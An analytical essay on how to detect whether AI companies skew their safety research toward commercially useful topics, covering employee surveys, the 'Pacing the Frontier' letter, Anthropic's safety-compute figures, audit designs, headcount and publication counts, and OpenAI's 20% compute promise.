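In a workforce of hundreds, a direct, anonymous question may be as accurate as a list experiment, even if many people lie. Suppose the true share is 20% and half of those people deny it. The direct question would give about 10%, an error of ten points, which is about the standard error of a list experiment with 400 people. List experiments make more sense in a survey of many companies, although the resulting average might hide large differences between them.

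### What safety researchers wanted to do

No published survey seems to have asked AI company employees both how they would allocate research effort and how their employer allocates it. The closest work in AI safety concerns research methods instead of topics. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 researchers. Survey respondents rated how often they did various kinds of research with human participants, and how much they would use each kind if they could. The difference between the two ratings gave a gap score for each method.

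Aspiration ratings were higher than practice ratings for every method and in every discipline, which Bo and colleagues interpret as a sign that researchers value studies of people more than they carry them out. This is plausible, but the questions made such gaps likely. Respondents rated practice from "never" to "always" and aspiration from "definitely not" to "definitely", so the two ratings measure different things. Respondents could also give every method a high aspiration score, because wanting more interviews did not mean giving up any experiments. Asking them to divide 100 points among the methods would have forced them to choose.

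Respondents rated lack of time (2.6 on a scale from 0 to 4) and lack of funding (2.3) as the main reasons they had not done such research. Career concerns scored 0.93. After losing a grant, one interviewee had to abandon a study that would have cost about $300,000, while another put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000. Human studies would therefore be rarer than researchers wish even if no company wanted to prevent them. Universities can also influence what people study. A doctoral student said their adviser wanted to improve benchmark scores, and planned to work their own interests into a thesis that still looked like ordinary AI research.

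Bo and colleagues' results provide very little evidence about AI companies, because only seven of the 93 survey respondents and one interviewee worked in industry. The researchers recruited mainly through a conference on safe and ethical AI, and acknowledge that their sample underrepresents industry relative to its influence.

Surveys that ask experts to rank research priorities record what they think the field should study, but not what their employers have them study. If a survey also recorded where each expert worked, an investigator could compare the views of a company's staff with its papers. However, rankings don't show what share of the effort experts think each topic should get. If one researcher divides 100 points among four topics as 50, 30, 15 and 5, and another divides them as 28, 26, 24 and 22, their rankings are identical, but 26 points would have to move for their allocations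 to match.

Researchers' ratings of danger are also a poor substitute for their research priorities. Bo and colleagues asked respondents to rate four risks, including biased decisions by AI systems and human extinction. The disciplines largely agreed on how serious each risk was, but technical researchers saw less advantage in human studies than social scientists did.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

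The largest public statement by AI company employees is *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from July 2026. One version lists 1,171 signatories, and the number later passed 1,200. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing the automation of AI research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter does not call for a stop or a pause.

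A signature shows support for being able to control the speed of development, but it doesn't show how the signatory thinks a company should divide its safety research. If a company halved all its research, every topic would keep the same share. One signatory might want extra time for work on deceptive models and another for studying how chatbots affect teenagers. Comments on the letter's website show some of this variety. Dawn Song wrote about AI agents that find and exploit weaknesses in software, while Laura Weidinger wrote about governance and whether the technology serves the public interest.

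The wording also makes it easy for people with different views to sign. Fortune (2026) called it careful and slightly vague. The blogger Zvi, who supports the letter, praised it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* for not requiring signatories to accept any particular view of the risks. That helps a petition attract support, but a survey of priorities needs wording that separates people with different views.

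Signing the letter did not necessarily mean disagreeing with an employer. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, according to Metz and Ghaffary in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. Both companies expressed support for the idea, according to Gold (2026) in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. Meta declined to comment. Signing might have taken more courage at Meta than at Anthropic, but that is only a guess. A missing name is even harder to interpret, because the employee may have disagreed with the letter, feared the consequences of signing or never seen it.

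### Agreement with a biased employer

Even a well-designed survey with honest answers could miss topic bias, because people tend to work for employers they agree with. Suppose half of a field's researchers would choose the allocation (30, 30, 20, 20) from the earlier example and the other half would choose (50, 30, 15, 5). If a company that wants the second allocation hires only people who prefer it, its employees will report a gap of zero. But the field's average preferred allocation would be (40, 30, 17.5, 12.5), which is 10 points away from the company's. Surveying people who turned down the company's job offers, or whom it rejected, would help reveal this selection.

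People may also come to share an employer's priorities after they join. Someone who spends three years on a topic learns why it is difficult, makes friends who work on it and builds a reputation in it. An investigator could survey new employees in their first month and again two years later. If their own allocations have moved towards the company's, they may have responded to pressure or learned something. The survey needs to keep including people who leave, because if those who disagree most quit, the average gap among the remaining staff will shrink even if nobody has changed their mind.

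Researchers may not notice their employer's influence on their priorities. A researcher who has never had data on addictive use may sincerely find the topic uninteresting, so a small gap between researchers' priorities and their employer's should not count as evidence that the employer's portfolio is unbiased.

### Disagreement with an unbiased employer

A large gap can also be misleading. Managers may know that another team is already studying a neglected topic, that an unpublished experiment failed, or that a product that poses a certain danger will never go on sale. Employees who lack these facts might ask for research that nobody needs. If the company agreed to share such information, the investigator could give it to a randomly chosen half of the respondents before they made their allocations. A smaller gap in the informed half would suggest that ignorance explained part of the disagreement.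 However, the company could choose to share only facts that made its decisions look good.

Opinions about industry influence are much easier to collect than evidence for it. *Alcohol industry involvement in science* (McCambridge and Mialon, 2018) reviewed 161 journal publications in which alcohol researchers discussed the industry's role in science. Most expressed serious concerns, including that company funding biased the evidence, though some researchers rejected these concerns. Few studies had tested whether the concerns were justified. A survey of AI safety researchers could similarly find that many employees believe commercial interests decide what they study, without independent evidence that they are right.

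To test whether the disagreement follows commercial interests, the investigator can compare the average difference for each topic with blind coders' ratings of its usefulness to the company. In the example, the employer gives 20 points more to instruction-following and 15 points fewer to effects on users than the researcher would. If most of the staff reported this pattern, it would be consistent with a commercial motive.

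Researchers elsewhere should answer the same questions about their own institutions, because most people with a manager or a funder would change something. Suppose company employees say on average that their employer gives effects on users 15 points too few, and university researchers say their departments give it 5 points too few. The 10-point difference could still reflect a difference in expertise or in managers' scientific judgement, so it would help to ask respondents why they think their own allocation differs from their institution's, and to offer reasons such as cost, lack of data, a scientific disagreement, or fear of harming sales. An employee who attended the meeting where a manager rejected a project may know the reason, and an investigator could ask whether others at the meeting remember it the same way.

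## Auditing disclosures of safety spending

A company's accounts and computing records cover every project it paid for, including those that never led to a paper. An audit of these records could show how the company divides its safety research among topics, without relying on what its employees remember. It would still miss projects the company never started.

### Anthropic's figures for one week in July

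Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed in September 2026 that AI companies report how much of their research AI performs, how well they oversee AI agents, and how they allocate computing power. Anthropic gave its own numbers for all three. Safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in a sample week, according to Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Within the research that AI itself carried out, safety work took about 12%. The sample week was 13–20 July, and safety work included alignment, interpretability and evaluations, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026).

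Anthropic called the figures conservative because it counted work as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026), Anthropic also warned that computing power is an imperfect measure of investment in safety because some safety research depends more on people.

The two percentages together reveal a little about a third number. If *x* is the fraction of R&D computing that went to AI-driven research, safety's share of the remaining R&D computing was:

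(6% − 12% × *x*) / (1 − *x*)

This can't be negative, so AI-driven research used no more than about half of the R&D computing. If it used a fifth, safety work took 4.5% of the remaining computing.

Several news outlets misreported the figures. Ghaffary's Bloomberg story, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, gave them as a range of 6% to 12% for "safety monitoring". The 12% describes one part of the research that the 6% covers, so the two figures do not form a range. Monitoring also usually means watching what AI systems do, which is different from studying how to make them safe. Scripps News repeated the range as a share of Anthropic's computing resources, but neither percentage covers the computing that Anthropic uses to serve its customers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) wrongly reported that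 AI-driven research accounted for 12% of R&D computing.

These mistakes could lead readers to see false trends. If Anthropic reported 7% next year, a reader who remembered "6% to 12% for monitoring" might think that safety's share had stayed the same or fallen, when it had risen.

### Two companies that both report 6%

Even a perfectly accurate total can't reveal topic bias, because it contains no information about topics. Take two companies that each use 100 units of computing power on R&D, six of them on safety:

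| Safety topic | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 4 | 0.5 |
| Resisting misuse | 1 | 0.5 |
| Deceptive models | 0.5 | 1 |
| Effects on users | 0.5 | 4 |
| Total | 6 | 6 |

Both companies would report 6%, but Company A uses two-thirds of its safety computing to make its products more useful, while Company B uses two-thirds to find out whether its products hurt people. Company A would have to move four of its six units to match Company B.

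A change in the total is just as uninformative. If Company A doubled its safety computing and put all the new units into instruction-following, it could truthfully report using 11% of its computing for safety (12 of 106 units). It would then look more committed to safety than Company B, even though research on how its products affect users would have fallen from 8% of its safety portfolio to 4%.

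An audit that could detect topic bias would have six steps:

1. Define safety work.
2. Choose the total that safety work is a share of.
3. Fix the period.
4. Have outsiders reclassify a random sample of projects.
5. Check the result against payroll and computing logs.
6. Break the result down by topic.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes an audit that covers much of what is needed to check disclosures of safety spending. The audit is meant to verify that companies that promise to slow down actually move computing power away from making their models more capable. It therefore sorts work into capabilities and everything else, and it would need to sort the work further by topic to help detect topic bias.

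### Defining safety work

Dual-use projects, which make a model both safer and more capable, are the hardest to classify. A company might use 4% of its R&D computing on work that only improves safety, 6% on dual-use work such as training on human feedback, and 90% on capabilities. Without changing its research, it could report spending 4% on safety by counting dual-use work as capabilities, 7% by counting half of it as safety, or 10% by counting all of it as safety.

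Anthropic's rule appears to put only evenly balanced projects on the capability side. Dean and Larsen's rule is stricter, because they count anything that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. If a quarter of the invented company's safety-only work turned out to improve capabilities slightly, the 4% would fall to 3% under their rule. They admit that a crisp definition is hard to give, but argue that the exact boundary matters little as long as companies can't use the other category to make their models much more capable.

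The boundary of what counts as safety strongly affects measurements of topic bias, because a strict rule excludes commercially useful safety topics. Suppose the invented company's 4% is split equally between work on deceptive models and work on effects on users. Its safety portfolio would look balanced, with half spent on effects on users, a subject that could embarrass the company. If the 6% spent on human feedback also counts as safety, effects on users make up only a fifth of the portfolio. An auditor should therefore keep dual-use work as a separate category, sort it by topic as well, and report the portfolio with and without it.

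### The denominator and the period

A company can report its safety computing as a share of its R&D computing, all its computing, or all its costs. Anthropic's accounts show why the choice matters. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026). Taking 6% of that gives $537 million, but that figure is wrong because much of the money paid for running Claude for customers.

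Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D computing in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference (running finished models), so R&D was about 60% of its computing costs. If that proportion held in 2026 and the sample week was typical, safety work used about $320 million of computing in six months. This would be 6% of R&D computing, 3.6% of all computing and infrastructure costs, and about 2% of operating costs, which were roughly $17 billion. The estimate excludes safety researchers' salaries, and Epoch AI calls its figures for Anthropic somewhat speculative.

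Chips also differ in speed. If a safety team has 100 old chips and the company's other researchers have 900 new ones that each do three times as much work, the safety team has 10% of the chips but only 3.6% of the computing power. Dean and Larsen ask companies to convert all their chip counts to a common unit and publish the conversion ratios.

They also want companies to estimate how much computing sits idle, for instance because new machines aren't yet running. In their example disclosure, 7% of all computing is idle. A company could leave idle machines out of the total to raise its safety percentage slightly, or reserve unused machines for a safety team and count them as safety work.

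A one-week sample can misrepresent a company's usual safety share. If a company normally uses 100 units a week on R&D, including six on safety, a large training run that adds another 100 units would halve the safety share to 3%, although the safety team's work hadn't changed. A company that chose its own sample week could pick one between training runs. Dean and Larsen propose a report every two weeks that covers the whole fortnight, so the company can't choose which period to report.

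Longer periods have a different problem, because the industry is growing so fast. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If total computing grows fourfold a year and a safety team's computing power stays constant, the team's share would fall from 6% to 4.2% in three months and to 1.5% in a year. An audit should therefore report amounts as well as percentages for each topic.

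### Reclassifying a sample of projects

A company's staff might classify projects generously, so outsiders need to check some of them. Dean and Larsen suggest that each disclosure describe about 30 projects from outside the capabilities category. The company would draw them at random, with each project's chance of selection proportional to the computing power it used. An auditor or any other reader could then judge whether the projects belong outside that category.

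Because larger projects are more likely to be sampled, the share of sampled projects that are misclassified estimates the share of computing that is misclassified. If three of 30 projects are actually capabilities work, the estimated error is 10%, with a 95% interval of about 2% to 27%. A reported safety share of 6% would then mean a true share between 4.4% and 5.9%. Even if none of the 30 were misclassified, the error could still be about 10%.

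The descriptions could also give outsiders their first rough breakdown of safety computing by topic, though Dean and Larsen don't propose them for that purpose. If six of the 30 projects dealt with effects on users, that topic's estimated share would be 20%, with an interval from about 8% to 39%. A year of fortnightly samples would supply 780 draws and narrow the margin to about three percentage points either way. The larger sample matters most for small topics. A topic with 2% of the safety computing has a 55% chance of not appearing in a sample of 30, so its absence from one report would mean very little.

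An auditor who samples only projects outside a company's capabilities category can find work wrongly labelled as safety, but will miss safety work labelled as capabilities. For a study of topics, the auditor should sample projects from inside the category too. Coders could sort the project descriptions blind if the company first removed its name and its own labels. The descriptions also need enough detail, because "research on user wellbeing" could mean measuring whether a chatbot makes lonely people lonelier or testing which tone of voice users like best.

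### Checking against logs and payroll

The auditor can sample only the projects on the list, so they have to make sure the list is complete. Dean and Larsen propose that companies log every job that runs on their chips. For a research job, the log would record who owns it, which chips it used and when, what code and data it used, and which AI agent started it, if one did. The auditor can then compare the log with the number of chips the company has.

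A company with 10,000 identical chips has 1.68 million chip-hours available in a week. If its log records 1.5 million as used and another 100,000 were idle, the remaining 80,000 are unaccounted for and can't be assigned to any research topic. Those missing hours are 4.8% of the total, nearly the share that a company like Anthropic might devote to safety.

Dean and Larsen consider this basic method too weak to stop a determined company from cheating. They worry especially that a company might use outside computing the log doesn't cover, or misclassify capabilities work. They argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6% even under heavy pressure to cheat. That would be precise enough for their purpose, which is to check whether capabilities work has fallen from about 66% of computing to 20%. But if the 6% refers to all computing, the error could be larger than the whole safety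 budget in their example, where research without significant benefits for capabilities gets 4%. An audit of safety topics would need to be much more precise.

Auditors can separately check payroll, which also covers research that needs little computing power. A company might have 100 safety researchers, 20 of whom interview people about their use of chatbots. If these 20 use 1% of the computing power used for safety research, an audit of computing power would suggest that the company almost ignores effects on users, although a fifth of its safety researchers study them. Conversely, a company that trains one large model to study deception could appear to focus on the subject while employing only two people on it.

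*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking what share of companies' AI R&D spending goes to capital, which would help show how much a measure based on computing alone leaves out. astrangeattractor's summary of the paper adds that companies could track how researchers divide their time, and that the most sensitive measurements could go only to governments or outside auditors. These proposals concern research automation, but time records labelled by topic would be just as useful for detecting topic bias. An auditor could compare them with the computing logs and ask about any topic that has many staff but almost no computing power, since its researchers may have had their requests for it refused.

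The last step is to publish the breakdown by narrow topic, covering both staff time and computing power. Delaying publication, as with a register of projects, would limit how much the breakdown helps competitors or people who want to misuse the company's models.

### What outsiders have estimated

Without access to payroll, outsiders have tried to count safety staff from public information. For *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg column published in March, Olson (2026) asked the companies for numbers. When they declined, she asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. The firm identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees, according to the column as republished by Mint. That is about 3.4% of employees.

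OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said the estimates were too low but again gave no alternatives. Anthropic said that safety was part of all its key teams and that the figure of 119 for its own staff materially understated the number whose job was to reduce risks. This objection is reasonable, since a search of job titles will miss an engineer on a product team who spends every day preventing misuse. But Glass.ai also considered people with titles as vague as "member of technical staff", safety fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which reward outsiders for finding flaws. Some of these people may not have been employees or full-time safety workers, so the count could be too low or too high.

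Using a later headcount with the Glass.ai count would make the estimate worse. Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes a headcount of about 5,300 at the end of September 2026 from the prospectus for Anthropic's planned public share sale. Dividing 119 by 5,300 gives 2.2%, but the two numbers are six months apart, and Anthropic's revenue grew enormously in between. The Glass.ai definition also combines making models share human values, securing them against attack, and keeping users from developing psychosis. Olson doesn't break the count down by type of work, so we can't tell from it whether any of the three is neglected.

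Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, measured publications instead. He collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, and used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to classify each one by title as safety, capabilities or something else. He fitted a curve to each company's safety share over time. Anthropic's share fell, OpenAI's rose and Google DeepMind's rose slightly. Finke concluded that someone judging by current output might rank Anthropic and OpenAI equally on safety.

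Finke acknowledged weaknesses in this approach, particularly that a post on one company's front page is not equivalent to a paper in another's index. Readers of the forum version of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* pointed out that Anthropic puts many safety posts on a separate alignment site that Finke hadn't searched, so part of Anthropic's apparent decline might come from a change in where it publishes. Another reader pointed out that companies publish little of their work on improving language models, and that Google DeepMind releases a lot of unrelated science, which lowers its safety share.

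Selective publication can easily make safety's share of a company's publications several times higher than its share of the company's research. If a company devotes 6% of its research to safety, and releases 60% of that work but only 10% of the rest, safety will make up 28% of its publications. A second company with the same 6% that released everything would appear to do far less. Staff, publications and computing power therefore measure different things, and a company whose safety share is 3% by one measure and 28% by another may be reporting both honestly.

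Prospectuses should be more reliable, because investors can sue over false statements in them. But companies don't have to list safety research as a separate expense. Epoch AI found detailed accounts for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which went public in January 2026. It sorted their costs into R&D computing, inference, staff and other expenses, with no category for safety.

Anthropic's draft prospectus didn't state how much the company had spent on safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. It acknowledged that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that the public version, filed on 26 October 2026, gives a figure for one subject, a $200 million commitment to work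 with governments on studying AI's economic and social effects.

Companies have an incentive to announce spending on topics that make them look good, and a figure for one topic doesn't show how a company divides its spending among topics. A reader can't tell whether $200 million is a large share of Anthropic's spending on research into the effects of AI, or whether the company would have spent the money anyway. The disclosure would be much more informative if Anthropic also gave comparable figures for the topics it announces less often.

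### Could anyone have checked OpenAI's 20%?

Outsiders can verify little when a company announces a percentage without publishing records. In 2023, for example, OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July of that year, to be used over four years. Olson's column gives the figure as 20% of the company's computing power, which is a much larger amount at a growing company.

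According to You's article, OpenAI's spending on computing has been roughly tripling each year. If computing power grew at the same rate, a company with 100 units in the first year of such a promise would have 300, 900 and 2,700 in the next three. Giving the safety team 20 units every year would keep the promise exactly, but the team's share would fall from 20% in the first year to 0.7% in the fourth, and would be 2% of the four-year total.

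To check the promise, an outsider would have needed to know how much computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, whether this included chips it had ordered but not received, and how much the team used. The timetable was also unclear. If OpenAI meant to supply most of the computing power in the fourth year, nobody could have shown that it was behind schedule when it disbanded the team after less than a year.

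Outsiders learned of the shortfall only because people familiar with the team talked to Kahn. Their accounts can't replace a log because they omit how much the team received and how it divided that amount among its projects. Even full compliance would have revealed nothing about topic bias, since the promise covered only the team's total and OpenAI could still have decided which problems the team worked on.

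A checkable promise of computing power for a safety team would state the amount in a standard unit, give a figure for each quarter, and name someone outside the company who would see the logs. It would also specify what happens to the computing power if the team closes.

### When a label earns a reward

Companies may relabel their existing work if regulators, investors or the public start to reward a high safety percentage. The best evidence comes from taxation. China has offered a large cut in corporate tax to firms whose R&D spending exceeds a set percentage of their sales. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) examined tax records in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* and found that many firms reported R&D spending just above the threshold. Some of these firms got there by reclassifying administrative expenses as R&D. Chen and colleagues estimate that relabelling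 accounted for about 24% of reported R&D, though the policy also produced some real research.

AI companies might relabel less, because the rewards for safety spending have so far been mostly reputational. But they might relabel more, because the boundary between safety and capabilities is vaguer than the boundary between research and office costs. Dean and Larsen point out that companies' labels may become more generous without anyone deliberately lying. A manager who needs computing power for a project and knows the company wants a higher safety figure has a reason to describe the project as safety work.

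A target for total safety spending could also create topic bias, even if every label were accurate. Suppose regulators required Company A, in the earlier example, to raise its safety share from 6% to 10% of R&D computing. The easiest way to comply would be to move four units from ordinary product research to research on following instructions, which is useful to the business anyway. Research on effects on users would stay at half a unit, so its share of the safety portfolio would fall from 8% to 5%, and the portfolio would become more commercial. Regulators could avoid this by setting minimum amounts for neglected topics, although they would then be choosing topics themselves.

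### Current commitments

No disclosure arrangement that companies have agreed to seems to require a breakdown of safety spending by topic. The closest is Anthropic's plan to embed independent evaluators from several organisations inside the company. Anthropic says they will have access to processes, systems and data comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, and will verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measurements such as those in its September post. This would let outsiders check the 6% figure. But the published measurement is not broken down by topic, and checking it would not produce a breakdown. Evaluators with access to the underlying project list could sort the projects by topic themselves, if their agreement with Anthropic allowed it.

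An agreement would also have to settle what the evaluators may publish. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, investigated in unusual depth how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR as saying that some of the findings that had most influenced its conclusions about risk were redacted from its public report. The need to protect company secrets may well justify such redactions. Still, an auditor who found that a company had stopped funding research on a harm of its products might be unable to say so, and readers might assume that the missing passage contained a trade secret.

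In September 2026, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The auditor could examine research spending, but the reported terms do not mention it. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first put their computing figures in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish, then move them to financial disclosures, where false statements carry more serious penalties. SB 53 does not require companies to report spending, so they would have to volunteer the figures.

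In late November 2026, OpenAI published perplexity scores, which measure how well a model predicts text after its initial training (Zvi, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers use perplexity to compare their models and set shared safety standards. He wrote that publishing the scores gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's progress, but that the need for shared standards outweighed this.

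The scores measure how capable OpenAI's models are becoming, not what its safety researchers study. But they weaken the confidentiality argument against an audit by topic. If OpenAI can publish numbers that reveal its progress to competitors, it is harder to justify withholding how many of its safety researchers study deception, misuse or the effects of chatbots on users.
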